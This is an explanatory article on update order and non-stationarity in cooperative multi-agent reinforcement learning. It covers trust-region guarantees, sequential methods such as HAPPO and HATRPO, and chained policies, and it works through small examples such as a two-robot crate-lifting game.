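# Update order and non-stationarity in multi-agent policy learning

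## What does it mean for agents to learn at the same time?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside other programs doing the same. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. The theory of this case is well developed and includes proofs that certain algorithms never make the agent worse, but much of it assumes that the agent's surroundings follow fixed rules. A second learner breaks this assumption because the value of one agent's actions now depends on what the other has learned. It then matters whether all agents change their behaviour at the same moment (a simultaneous update) or one after another (a sequential update).

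### Two robots and a crate

Suppose two robots, A and B, stand on either side of a crate. At each step, each robot either lifts or waits. If both lift, the crate reaches a shelf and the team receives a reward of 10. If only one lifts, the crate tips back and the team loses 2. If both wait, the reward is 0. The episode ends only when the crate reaches the shelf.

This is a small Markov game, which has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. It also has rewards and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Here γ is 0.5, so a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one. The game is cooperative because the robots share every reward. The analysis changes considerably when rewards conflict.

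A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each action in each state. Robot A's policy is a single number, the probability that it lifts while the crate is on the floor. The joint policy is the pair of numbers for A and B. Both start at 0.5.

The return, J, is the expected discounted sum of rewards under a joint policy. On each step, both robots lift with probability 0.25 and only one lifts with probability 0.5, so the expected reward is 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. With probability 0.75 they then face the same crate again, with future rewards discounted by half. So J = 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 × J, which gives J = 2.4.

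The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the current policy's average expected return in that state. If A lifts now and both robots then carry on as before, the expected return is 4.6. If A waits now instead, it is 0.2. The average is 2.4, so lifting has an advantage of +2.2 and waiting has an advantage of −2.2. A should therefore learn to lift more often.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The two robots are at an equilibrium when both always lift, which gives a return of 10. They are also at an equilibrium when both always wait, because a robot that starts lifting alone only collects penalties, but this gives a return of 0. Agents can therefore reach an equilibrium without learning anything useful.

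### Non-stationarity

Now hold A's policy at 0.5 and change only B's.

| B's probability of lifting | Value to A of lifting | Value to A of waiting | Return J | A's advantage for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | +2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The crate, the rewards and A's policy are the same in every row, but lifting goes from being A's better action to its worse one.

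Non-stationarity is this change in an agent's effective environment caused by other agents changing their policies. To find the environment that A effectively faces, average the game's transitions and rewards over B's choices; when B's policy changes, so does the average. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write the consequence as an inequality. If agent i keeps its policy πⁱ while the others move from their policies at iteration k to those at iteration k+1, then in general

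J(πⁱ, others at k) ≠ J(πⁱ, others at k+1).

Randomness alone does not make the environment non-stationary. If robot B always decides whether to lift by flipping a coin, its actions are unpredictable but its policy is stationary, so robot A can treat B as part of the environment.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, pointed out that an agent learning among other learners faces a non-stationary environment, so the usual convergence proof for its value estimates no longer applies. They compared independent learners, which ignore the other agents, with joint-action learners, which estimate a value for every combination of actions and count the others' past actions. Both kinds learned to coordinate without that guarantee in an easy two-agent game that gave a reward of 10 for matching choices and 0 otherwise. The independent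 learners did so quickly, and the extra information gave the joint-action learners only a modest advantage.

Nearly two decades later, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) described the problem in general terms. The value of a state depends on the joint policy, so an agent has no single optimal policy, only a best response to the others' current policies. If the others stop learning, single-agent methods suffice again. The survey sorted algorithms by how they handle the other agents' learning, from ignoring the other agents, through forgetting old experience, to modelling how the others reason. The definition has hardly changed since. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes non-stationarity as the same observed state and action yielding different distributions of rewards and next states, and adds that the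 effect grows the less agents know about each other's policies.

### The state transition shift

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, turned this description into a quantity. Their state transition shift is the change, from before an update to after it, in the probability that an agent in state s moves next to state s′:

Δ(s′|s) = Σₐ [ P_new(s′|s,a) · π_new(a|s) − P_old(s′|s,a) · π_old(a|s) ]

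Here π is the agent's own policy, and P is the transition probability that agent experiences, averaged over the other agents' behaviour. The sum runs over the agent's own actions.

Suppose A raises its probability of lifting from 0.5 to 0.8, while B, after an unlucky batch of experience, drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance that the crate reaches the shelf on a given step goes from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a shift of −0.09. It splits in two:

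- The endogenous part comes from A's own update, with B held at its old policy: (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.15.
- The exogenous part comes from B's update, with A already at its new policy: 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.24.

B's update more than cancelled the gain from A's. With more than two agents, swapping in one new policy at a time gives each agent its own term. The sizes of the terms depend on the order of swapping (taking B first gives −0.15 and +0.06), but the total does not. Sun and colleagues attach rewards to states alone, so in their setting one agent's policy change affects another only through transitions. In the crate game, B's change also alters A's rewards for lifting.

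### The single-agent guarantee and why it needs a fixed world

The split matters because of a theorem about single agents. A learner gathers a batch of rollouts, or experience from running a fixed joint policy, and must use this data about its old policy to evaluate a new one. The surrogate objective, L, estimates the new policy's return from the old policy's data. L is the old return plus the new policy's expected advantage, weighted by how often the old policy visited each state. L doesn't account for the new policy visiting states at different rates, so the estimate is good only when the new policy is close to the old one.

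Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved how far it can be off:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KL(old, new), where C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²

KL is the largest KL divergence at any state, where KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and max|A| is the largest absolute advantage. The proof first uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The KL version follows because the squared total variation never exceeds the KL divergence.

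If the advantages are exact, a learner that chooses the policy with the highest right-hand side improves monotonically, meaning that its return never falls from one iteration to the next. When the new policy equals the old one, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals J(old), so the highest right-hand side is at least J(old). The true return is at least as high as the right-hand side, so it is also at least J(old).

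With B fixed at 0.5, the constant C for robot A is 4 × 0.5 × 2.2 / 0.25 = 17.6. If A moves from 0.5 to 0.55, the surrogate is 2.75 and the penalty is 0.09, so the theorem guarantees a return of at least 2.66, above the old 2.4. If A jumps to 0.8, the surrogate is 4.51 but the penalty is 3.93, so the guaranteed return falls to about 0.6. The true return after the jump is 4.29, so the step is an improvement even though the theorem doesn't guarantee one. This trade-off leads to the idea of a trust region, a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. The practical algorithm, TRPO, caps the average KL divergence and drops the penalty, since the theoretical C would allow only tiny steps.

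All of this assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. The proof compares how likely each move from s to s′ is under the old and the new policy. If P is fixed, the difference is (π_new − π_old) · P, so limiting the change in policy limits the difference. Sun and colleagues locate the multi-agent failure at this step. When P changes as well, there is an extra term, π_new · (P_new − P_old). This term is the exogenous part of the shift, and A cannot limit it by limiting its own policy change. If A takes its cautious step to 0.55, with its floor of 2.66, and B drops to 0.2 at the same time, the return is 0.07. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumed that B stayed at 0.5. The theorem would also still hold for one learner that controlled both robots and treated each pair of actions as a single action. The problem arises when each agent measures and limits only its own change.

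Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler relative of TRPO, and most of the multi-agent methods build on it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines the ratio r as an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For each sampled action, the algorithm maximises the smaller of r · A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, where A is the estimated advantage and "clip" keeps r within the interval. With the suggested ε of 0.2, raising robot A's lifting probability beyond 0.6, where the ratio reaches 1.2, does not increase the objective further. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, this version had an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping is not a true trust region because it limits the incentive to move but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence,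 as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes.

### Three ways to organise training

*Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) classifies cooperative methods by when agents update and when they collect data. It defines a stage as a period in which every agent updates once. Suppose A moves from 0.5 to 0.6 in one stage. B's learning algorithm then estimates the value of lifting, which is 5.82 under A's new policy.

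When agents update simultaneously, both robots compute their updates from the same batch of rollouts, collected under the old joint policy, and switch together. B's estimate for lifting is still 4.6 because its calculation doesn't include A's update. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) works this way. It commonly uses shared parameters, so one neural network serves as every agent's policy. It also uses a centralised critic, a value estimator with access to the whole team's state during training, although each agent later acts on its own observations.

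When agents update **one after another on one batch**, A updates first, and B then updates from the same rollouts while taking A's change into account. The rollouts are now stale data because A generated them while lifting half of the time. B's algorithm can correct for this by weighting each step by A's probability ratio, which is 1.2 for steps on which A lifted and 0.8 for steps on which A waited. That brings the figure to 5.68. A gap remains because the estimate of what happens on later steps still reflects the old A. Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO), from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), uses this approach. So does Wang and colleagues' A2PO, which adds a correction for those later steps.

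**Agents can update one after another, with fresh rollouts each time.** A updates, the robots run again, and B learns from the new data. B's figure is then the correct 5.82, apart from sampling noise. During its turn, each agent faces a stationary single-agent problem, so the trust-region theorem applies without modification. Bertsekas proposed a framework of this kind in 2021. The drawback is that a team of n agents needs n batches of data per stage, and each agent's update uses only one of them.

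### Update order and action order

Sequential updating raises the question of which agent should learn first. This is easy to confuse with which agent should move first within an episode, which some methods optimise instead. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2025) study the order of moves in *PMAT*, which generates the team's actions one agent at a time so that later agents can condition on earlier choices. It learns a score for each agent's observation that determines which agents are likely to go early. In their football example, the player with the clear shot chooses first and decides to shoot, and the teammate with the ball then decides to pass.

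In the crate game, the difference is large. If A acts first and B copies it, neither agent ever lifts alone, and the return is 6.67 with A still lifting only half of the time. Action order changes what B can observe and therefore which policies the team can use, whereas update order changes only the information used in each learning step. HAPPO, for example, updates its agents one at a time, but the agents act simultaneously.

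## How can two updates that each help make the result worse?

In the crate game, the return fell because an unlucky batch of experience sent robot B the wrong way. The return can also fall without bad data. Even if two agents each know exactly how their own actions affect the team, and each takes a step that would raise the return on its own, the two steps together can lower it.

Kuba and colleagues show this with a one-state, one-step game. Agent 1 picks a number a1, agent 2 picks a number a2, and both receive the product a1·a2 as their reward. Each policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 1, and learning changes only its mean. The agents draw their numbers independently, so the expected return is the product of the means, J = μ1·μ2.

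The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, which gives a return of −0.0625. Each agent's trust region has a KL limit of 0.5. For two Gaussians with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, so each mean can move by at most 1.

Agent 2's mean is positive, so agent 1 should raise its own. It moves from −0.25 to 0.75, which would give a return of 0.1875 if agent 2 didn't change. Agent 1's mean was negative before the update, so agent 2 moves from 0.25 to −0.75, which would also give 0.1875 if agent 1 didn't change. When both update together, the return is 0.75 × −0.75 = −0.5625. Each agent changed sign to match the other's old mean, so their new means still have opposite signs and are further apart.

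If the agents update in turn, agent 1 moves to 0.75 first. Its mean is now positive, so agent 2 moves up to 1.25. The return is then 0.9375, the highest possible within the two limits. Kuba and colleagues designed their sequential algorithm to prevent individually helpful updates from combining to lower the return.

Neither agent made an estimation error here. The game has no later states, so the surrogate objective gives each agent's exact return as long as the other agent's policy does not change.

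### How the step size matters

Now let each mean move by s instead of 1. Simultaneous updates give (−0.25 + s)(0.25 − s), which equals −(s − 0.25)².

| Step size s | Return after simultaneous updates | Return after sequential updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 0.1 | −0.0225 | −0.0225 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.0225 | 0.0975 |
| 0.5 | −0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | −0.5625 | 0.9375 |

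Simultaneous updates improve the return whenever s is between 0 and 0.5, so a KL limit below 0.125, a quarter of the limit in the example, would have prevented the loss. Simultaneous and sequential updates take identical steps until s exceeds 0.25, because agent 1's mean is still negative when agent 2 updates, and agent 2 therefore moves down in either scheme. When s is above 0.25, agent 1's update moves its mean past zero, which reverses agent 2's best direction.

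Kuba and colleagues write that the reward increases in each agent's update direction but decreases in the joint direction. That is true of the full step, but the reward at first increases in the joint direction too, with a slope of 0.5, the sum of the two agents' slopes of 0.25. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) presents the same game and states that, for the reward to decrease, the means must start with opposite signs and the learning rate must be large. If both means start at 0.25, simultaneous full steps raise the return from 0.0625 to 1.5625, a gain of 1.5, while each step alone would gain 0.25.

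Small steps from the original start cause a different problem. Suppose the agents use exact gradients with learning rate η, so that μ1 changes by η·μ2 and μ2 by η·μ1. Each simultaneous update then multiplies both means by 1 − η, so they approach (0, 0). This is a saddle point, where the return rises if the means move away in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. The gradient is zero there, and the point is also a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can change the return alone.

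Sequential updates move toward the same saddle point. They come within 0.08 of it after 19 stages with η = 0.1, and within 0.025 with η = 0.01. They then move away because agent 2 responds to agent 1's slightly changed mean, which pushes the pair off the line that leads into the saddle. Simultaneous updates would also escape from any start where the means do not exactly cancel, since the sum μ1 + μ2 grows by a factor of 1 + η at every update. In practice, sampling noise would be enough to prevent exact cancellation. Taking turns therefore makes little difference when the steps are small.

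### The cross term

The same accounting works for any smooth return. Let θ1 and θ2 be the two agents' policy parameters and v1 and v2 their steps. Then

J(θ + v) = J(θ) + g1·v1 + g2·v2 + ½ v1ᵀH11v1 + ½ v2ᵀH22v2 + v1ᵀH12v2 + smaller terms

Here g1 and g2 are the gradients of J with respect to each agent's parameters, and H11 and H22 describe how each gradient changes as that agent's own parameters move. H12 describes how agent 1's gradient changes as agent 2's parameters move, so it measures the non-stationarity that agent 2's updates cause for agent 1.

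If agent 1 treats agent 2 as fixed, it can account for every term that contains only v1. The cross term, v1ᵀH12v2, is zero unless both agents move, so neither agent's calculation includes it. In the product game, H11 and H22 are zero, H12 is 1 and there are no higher-order terms. The full steps are v1 = +1 and v2 = −1. Each step alone would raise the return by 0.25, but together they add a cross term of −1, so the return changes by 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5.

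Halving both agents' steps halves the gradient terms but cuts the cross term to a quarter, because the cross term scales with the product of the steps. Simultaneous steps are therefore safe if they are small enough and the gradient isn't zero. Larger teams need more care because n agents have n gradient terms but n(n − 1)/2 cross terms.

A cross term can also help. In the crate game, if one robot alone raises its lifting probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the return rises by 0.68. If both do, it rises by 1.48, more than twice as much, because lifting is worth more when the partner lifts more often.

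Zhong and colleagues give an example with discrete actions in which the cross term lowers the return. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The reward is 2 if their choices differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. If each agent chooses 0 with probability 0.7, the expected return is 0.75. Either agent could raise it to 1.1 by always choosing 1 if the other did not change. If both switch, the return falls to −1, the lowest possible. Small steps would again have raised the return. If each agent raises its probability of choosing 1 by d, the return changes by d − 5d², which is positive for any positive d below 0.2.

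Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, prove that agents cannot in general tell from their own information whether the cross term will help or hurt. Their proof uses two games that look the same to each agent separately. In a simple numerical version, each agent outputs x = 1 with probability 0.5 and x = 0 otherwise, and is considering raising that probability to 0.9. The reward is −0.1(x1 + x2) plus (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) in the first game, and minus that product in the second. In both games, either agent moving alone lowers the return by 0.04. If both move, the return rises by 0.08 in the first game and falls by 0.24 in the second. A rule that uses only each agent's own expected gain, the size of its policy change and how often it acts must behave the same way in both games. Liu and Xiong show that any such rule gives up at least half of the attainable gain, here 0.04,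 in one of them.

The first of these games is the reverse of the a1·a2 example, because two changes that each make the result worse alone improve it together. A team that accepts only changes that help on their own would never make either one, whether its agents update all at once or in turn.

Liu and Xiong also bound the size of the cross term. They study teams of language models in which one agent acts at a time, and show that for two agents the cross term is at most

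4 · G · n1 · n2 · α1 · α2

where G bounds the total absolute reward in an episode, n1 and n2 are the most times each agent can act in it, and α1 and α2 are the largest changes in their policies, measured by total variation. Agents that never act in the same episode have no cross term. For agents that act many times per episode, the limit on each policy change has to be much tighter to give the same protection.

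### Simultaneous gradients are the joint gradient

When agents share a reward, they all differentiate the same objective J. The gradient of J with respect to all the parameters is the list of each agent's gradients. If every agent computes its exact gradient at the same old joint policy and they all step at once with the same learning rate, the team takes the same gradient step on J as a single learner controlling all the parameters would.

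Standard optimisation theory then applies. If L is the largest curvature of J in any direction, a gradient step with a learning rate below 2/L improves the return unless the gradient is zero. In the product game L is 1, so the limit is η = 2. A step at that rate from the original start moves each mean by 0.5, which matches the table.

In a cooperative team, simultaneous updates along exact gradients can make the result worse when the steps are large enough for the cross terms between agents' updates to outweigh the gradient terms. The gradients themselves do not conflict, because together they form the gradient of the shared return. This reasoning does not carry over to agents with separate returns, whose combined gradients are generally not the gradient of any single function.

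*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves that parallel updates can converge in Markov potential games. These games have a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Cooperative games are a special case. In the paper's algorithm, all agents update in parallel from exact values, using a variant of the gradient step that omits the weight for how often each state occurs. The algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing alone, in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². When the agents must estimate the values from samples, using a linear approximation, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵. The result guarantees only an approximate Nash equilibrium,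 which could be (0, 0) in the product game.

Practical methods take much larger steps than this theory allows and rely on trust regions to keep those steps safe. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) justifies simultaneous updates on the grounds that, with mechanisms such as PPO clipping, agents "safely and collectively step toward a unified new joint policy". This argument needs a further condition. In the product game, both agents stayed within their trust regions and the return still fell, because those limits did not account for the cross term.

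### Agent-Chained Policy Optimization

Another approach changes what the policies depend on. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) puts the agents in a fixed order and lets each policy depend on the state and on the action probabilities of the agents before it. The agents still act at the same time, and no agent sees another's action. If they all observe the same state and each has copies of the earlier agents' policies, they can compute those probabilities without communicating.

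In one game from the paper, the reward is 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if exactly one chooses B, and −10 if both choose B. Both agents start by choosing A. With ordinary policies, each would gain by switching to B alone, so a full simultaneous update makes both switch and gives −10. The next update sends both back to A. In the chained version, agent 2's policy specifies a reply to each choice agent 1 can make. Agent 2 initially replies to everything with A, so agent 1 switches to B. In the same update, agent 2 learns to reply to A with B and to B with A. Agent 1 now plays B, agent 2 replies with A, and the reward is 1. Both agents made a full update from old information, but agent 2's new policy already included a reply to agent 1's new choice.

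Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the joint gradient equals, up to a constant factor, a sum of one term per agent, each involving only that agent's policy and critic. The proof treats the team as a single learner that makes one small decision per agent at each step, applies the usual policy-gradient theorem to it, and groups the terms by agent. Each agent's critic learns from the next agent's critic, and the last agent's critic learns from the reward. The agents can therefore update independently, and their updates together make one step on the joint gradient.

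As shown above, ordinary policies with a shared reward already have this additive property. The theorem extends it to policies that depend on one another. But the theorem concerns only the gradient and sets no safe step size, so it doesn't guarantee that a finite update improves the return.

The other result is that repeated chained updates converge to the best joint policy in small problems where the algorithm can compute every value exactly. This is stronger than reaching a Nash equilibrium. In one example game, the payoff is 5 if both agents choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if their choices differ. If both agents start at A, ordinary simultaneous or sequential updates leave them there. With chained updates, agent 2 first learns to match whatever agent 1 chooses, and agent 1 then switches to C. This works because the algorithm computes agent 2's reply to C even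 though agent 1 has never chosen C. An agent that learns from experience would have to encounter C before it could learn that reply.

ACPPO, the PPO version of the method, treats the earlier agents' probabilities as fixed inputs when it differentiates a later agent's policy. This omits the effect of an earlier agent's parameters on later agents' choices, a term that Matsunaga and colleagues write out. ACPPO's updates therefore add up to only an approximation of the joint gradient.

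In a simulated warehouse where robots fetch and return shelves, ACPPO still beat MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO (the TRPO version of HAPPO) on all eight tasks, with the widest margins at 8 and 12 robots. The results were closer on five StarCraft tasks, where ACPPO had the highest mean return on two and many of the differences were within the standard errors. When Matsunaga and colleagues kept the extra inputs but removed the chained critics on four of the warehouse tasks, performance fell to about MAPPO's level, so the gain came from how the method assigns credit to each agent. With 12 robots, training took 23 hours, compared with 16 for MAPPO and 82 for HAPPO, which updates agents one at a time.

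## How does updating agents in turn guarantee improvement?

In the product game, updating in turn avoided the loss because agent 2 chose its step after agent 1 had moved. More generally, in any cooperative Markov game, the team's return never falls from one stage to the next if each agent takes account of the updates before its own. The best-known version of this result, by Kuba and colleagues, combines turn-taking with trust regions. An earlier version by Dimitri Bertsekas needs no trust region, which makes it easier to see why taking turns works.

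### Agent-by-agent policy iteration

In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2019) considered teams that can compute the value of every action exactly. Each agent starts with one fixed action for each state, and the agents then improve these choices in turn. In every state, agent 1 picks the action with the highest expected return, assuming that the others keep their old actions on this step and that everyone follows the old joint policy afterwards. Agent 2 makes the same calculation with agent 1's new action in place, agent 3 with both new actions in place, and so on.

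Each agent could keep its old action, so no agent's choice lowers the expected return. In every state, following the new joint policy for one step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as good as following the old one throughout. The same is true in whatever state comes next, so two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one. Repeating the argument shows that following the new policy forever is at least as good as following the old one.

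Bertsekas also described a two-agent game in which the team's cost doubles when both agents switch at the same time. If agent 2 knows about agent 1's switch, the cost disappears.

Taking turns also takes much less computation than searching over joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, but updating them one at a time takes only 50 evaluations per state. Bertsekas proved that if agents keep their old action when there is a tie, the procedure stops after a finite number of iterations at a Nash equilibrium of the cooperative game. In *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2020) extended the result to methods that improve each policy without first evaluating it in full.

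A team that learns from experience rarely has exact values for every state, so it improves its policies on average over the states in a batch of rollouts. The policies can improve on average yet get worse in some states, and the new joint policy may visit those states more often. The trust region is meant to limit the resulting loss.

### Dividing the advantage among the agents

Kuba and colleagues start from an identity that they call the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma. Put the agents in any order. Let Q(s, a₁…aₘ) be the expected return in state s if the first m agents take the listed actions now, the remaining agents draw their actions from their old policies, and everyone follows the old joint policy afterwards. With no actions listed, this is V(s), the average value of the state. Agent m's advantage is what its action adds, given the actions of the agents before it:

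Aₘ(s, a₁…aₘ) = Q(s, a₁…aₘ) − Q(s, a₁…aₘ₋₁)

The lemma states that these advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action:

A(s, a₁…aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁…aₙ)

The proof is a telescoping sum. Written out, the right-hand side is

[Q(s, a₁) − V(s)] + [Q(s, a₁, a₂) − Q(s, a₁)] + … + [Q(s, a₁…aₙ) − Q(s, a₁…aₙ₋₁)]

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the joint advantage, Q(s, a₁…aₙ) − V(s), remains.

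In the crate game, with both robots lifting half of the time, V is 2.4. If A comes first in the order, the numbers are:

| A's action | B's action | Value of the joint action | A's advantage | B's advantage, given A's action | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Lift | 10 | +2.2 | +5.4 | +7.6 |
| Lift | Wait | −0.8 | +2.2 | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| Wait | Lift | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
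| Wait | Wait | 1.2 | −2.2 | +1.0 | −1.2 |

The order changes how much credit each agent receives but not the total. When A lifts and B waits, A gets +2.2 and B gets −5.4, for a total of −3.2. If B came first, B would get −2.2 and A would get −1.0, which adds up to the same total.

Some earlier methods, such as QMIX, assume that the team's value can be built from a separate value for each agent. The lemma doesn't need this assumption because each agent's advantage can depend on the actions of the agents before it.

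### Why the return cannot fall

Kuba and colleagues apply the single-agent trust-region theorem to one imaginary learner that controls the whole team, and then split both parts of the bound between the agents. The lemma splits the expected advantage. The KL divergence splits because the agents choose their actions independently, so in any state the divergence between two joint policies is the sum of the agents' own divergences. The result is

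J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σₘ [ Lₘ − C · KLₘ ]

Lₘ, agent m's share of the surrogate objective, is the expected value of Aₘ when agents 1 to m use their new policies, with states weighted by how often the old joint policy visits them. KLₘ is the largest KL divergence, at any state, between agent m's old and new policies. C has the same formula as before but uses the largest joint advantage.

The term for agent m depends only on the new policies of agents 1 to m. Agent m can therefore compute its term as soon as the agents before it have updated, and later updates cannot change that term.

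An agent can also make its term exactly zero by keeping its old policy. Its KL divergence and average advantage are then both zero, whatever the earlier agents have done. In the table, if A lifts, B's two advantages are +5.4 and −5.4, which average to zero because B's old policy chooses both actions equally often. If A waits, they are −1.0 and +1.0, which also average to zero. Since keeping the old policy gives zero, the best available policy gives at least zero. Every term in the sum is then at least zero, so J(new) is at least J(old).

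An agent doesn't have to find its best policy for this to work, because any policy with a positive term raises the guaranteed return. But the comparison is between the start and end of a stage, and Wang and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee that each agent's update is an improvement.

### The policy-iteration algorithm

Each stage of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the joint advantage of every joint action in every state, and from these compute C.
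2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. Let the first agent choose the policy that maximises L₁ − C · KL₁.
4. Let each later agent m maximise Lₘ − C · KLₘ, using the new policies of the agents before it.
5. Switch to the new joint policy and start again.

In the crate game the largest joint advantage is 7.6, so C is 60.8, compared with 17.6 when B was a fixed part of A's environment. If A goes first, its best move is from 0.5 to about 0.529, which adds 0.10 to the guaranteed return. Lifting is now worth slightly more to B, so B moves to about 0.531 and adds another 0.12. The true return after the stage is 2.83, which is above the guaranteed 2.62.

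Bertsekas's method allows the order of agents to change from one policy improvement to the next, though Kuba and colleagues describe it as needing a fixed order and contrast it with their random order. Their main additions to his method are the trust region, policies that assign probabilities to actions, and a way to estimate each agent's objective from samples.

### HATRPO and HAPPO

In a large game, no one can compute the advantage of every joint action. Estimating Lₘ directly would also be awkward, because each agent's advantage depends on a different number of other agents' actions. Kuba and colleagues prove that an estimate of the joint advantage is enough. In each state, agent m's expected advantage equals the average, over actions drawn from the *old* joint policy, of

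(rₘ − 1) · r₁ · r₂ · … · rₘ₋₁ · A

Here rₘ is agent m's probability ratio and A is the joint advantage. The earlier agents' ratios give more weight to actions those agents now take more often, so one batch of old rollouts can be used to update every agent.

Suppose A has moved from 0.5 to 0.6. B then learns from these weighted advantages:

| Actions in the batch | Joint advantage | A's ratio | Weighted advantage |
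|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | +7.6 | 1.2 | +9.12 |
| A lifts, B waits | −3.2 | 1.2 | −3.84 |
| A waits, B lifts | −3.2 | 0.8 | −2.56 |
| Both wait | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.96 |

The four combinations are equally common in the old data. Lifting therefore averages +3.28 for B, and waiting averages −2.40, a difference of 5.68. Without the ratios, the difference would be only 4.4. Both averages include 0.44 that comes from A's own update. The "−1" in the formula removes this 0.44, but because the 0.44 is the same for both of B's actions, it doesn't affect which way B moves.

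The team collects a batch, and a single critic estimates the joint advantages. The first agent updates using these advantages, and the algorithm then multiplies them by that agent's ratios and passes them to the second agent. This repeats for each agent, so each one's advantages are multiplied by the ratios of all the agents that updated before it. After every agent has updated, the algorithm trains the critic on the same batch.

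Heterogeneous-agent TRPO (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) both update agents in turn, but they limit each step differently. "Heterogeneous" here means each agent has its own policy and may have different actions available from its teammates.

- **HATRPO** maximises each agent's objective subject to a limit on its average KL divergence. It approximates the objective with a straight line and the KL divergence with a quadratic curve, which together give a direction and a maximum step. It then shortens the step until the estimated objective improves by a required amount.
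- **HAPPO** uses the PPO objective with the weighted advantage in place of the ordinary one. It clips the updating agent's own ratio but leaves the product of the earlier ratios unclipped.

Neither algorithm uses the penalty C · KLₘ, so the bound above does not directly cover them.

### Where the cross terms go

Sequential updates include the cross term for each pair of agents in the objective of whichever agent updates later, while simultaneous updates leave these terms out.

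The two-action game from Zhong and colleagues, in which the agents earn most when their choices differ, shows this exactly, because it lasts only one step. From the same starting policies as before, either agent would gain 0.35 by switching alone to always choosing 1. After agent 1 makes that switch, the weighted advantage of agent 2 making it too is −2.1. The difference, −2.45, is the cross term. Agent 2 now does better by always choosing 0, which adds 0.9 to agent 1's gain of 0.35 and brings the return from 0.75 to 2, the maximum.

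In longer games, the surrogate objective still differs from the true gain, because the ratios correct only for the current step and the data still has the mix of states produced by the old policies. If both robots in the crate game move from 0.5 to 0.6, the surrogate objective predicts a gain of 1.61, but the true gain is 1.48. The KL penalty has to offset errors of this kind.

### The cost of multiplying ratios

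The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it can be very noisy because each additional agent multiplies it by another ratio. Le and Ta (2026) point out in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* that the improvement guarantee assumes the exact expected advantage, while HATRPO and HAPPO estimate it from samples.

Le and Ta construct a one-state game in which every agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team receives 1 if at least half choose 1 and −1 otherwise. All agents start by choosing at random. Every agent then has a reason to favour 1, so the ratios tend to rise together. After k agents have updated, the expected product of their ratios under the new policies is at least 1.5ᵏ/2. For the last agent in a team of 18, 17 have already updated, so this lower bound is about 490. The product appears in their upper bound on the variance, so the variance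 can be high when the product is large, but it need not be. When they trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the measured variance reached about a million for agents late in the order.

Le and Ta clip the estimate so that the earlier agents' ratios cannot inflate it without limit. Clipping introduces some bias, but they still prove a bound on improvement for the clipped objective. They also prove that the distance from a Nash equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations, whereas the original theorem gives no convergence rate.

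### What the updates converge to

Kuba and colleagues prove that every limit point of the policy-iteration algorithm is a Nash equilibrium, where a limit point is a joint policy that the sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to. The theorem requires that:

- all agents share the same reward
- the advantages are exact
- every policy gives each action at least some small probability η
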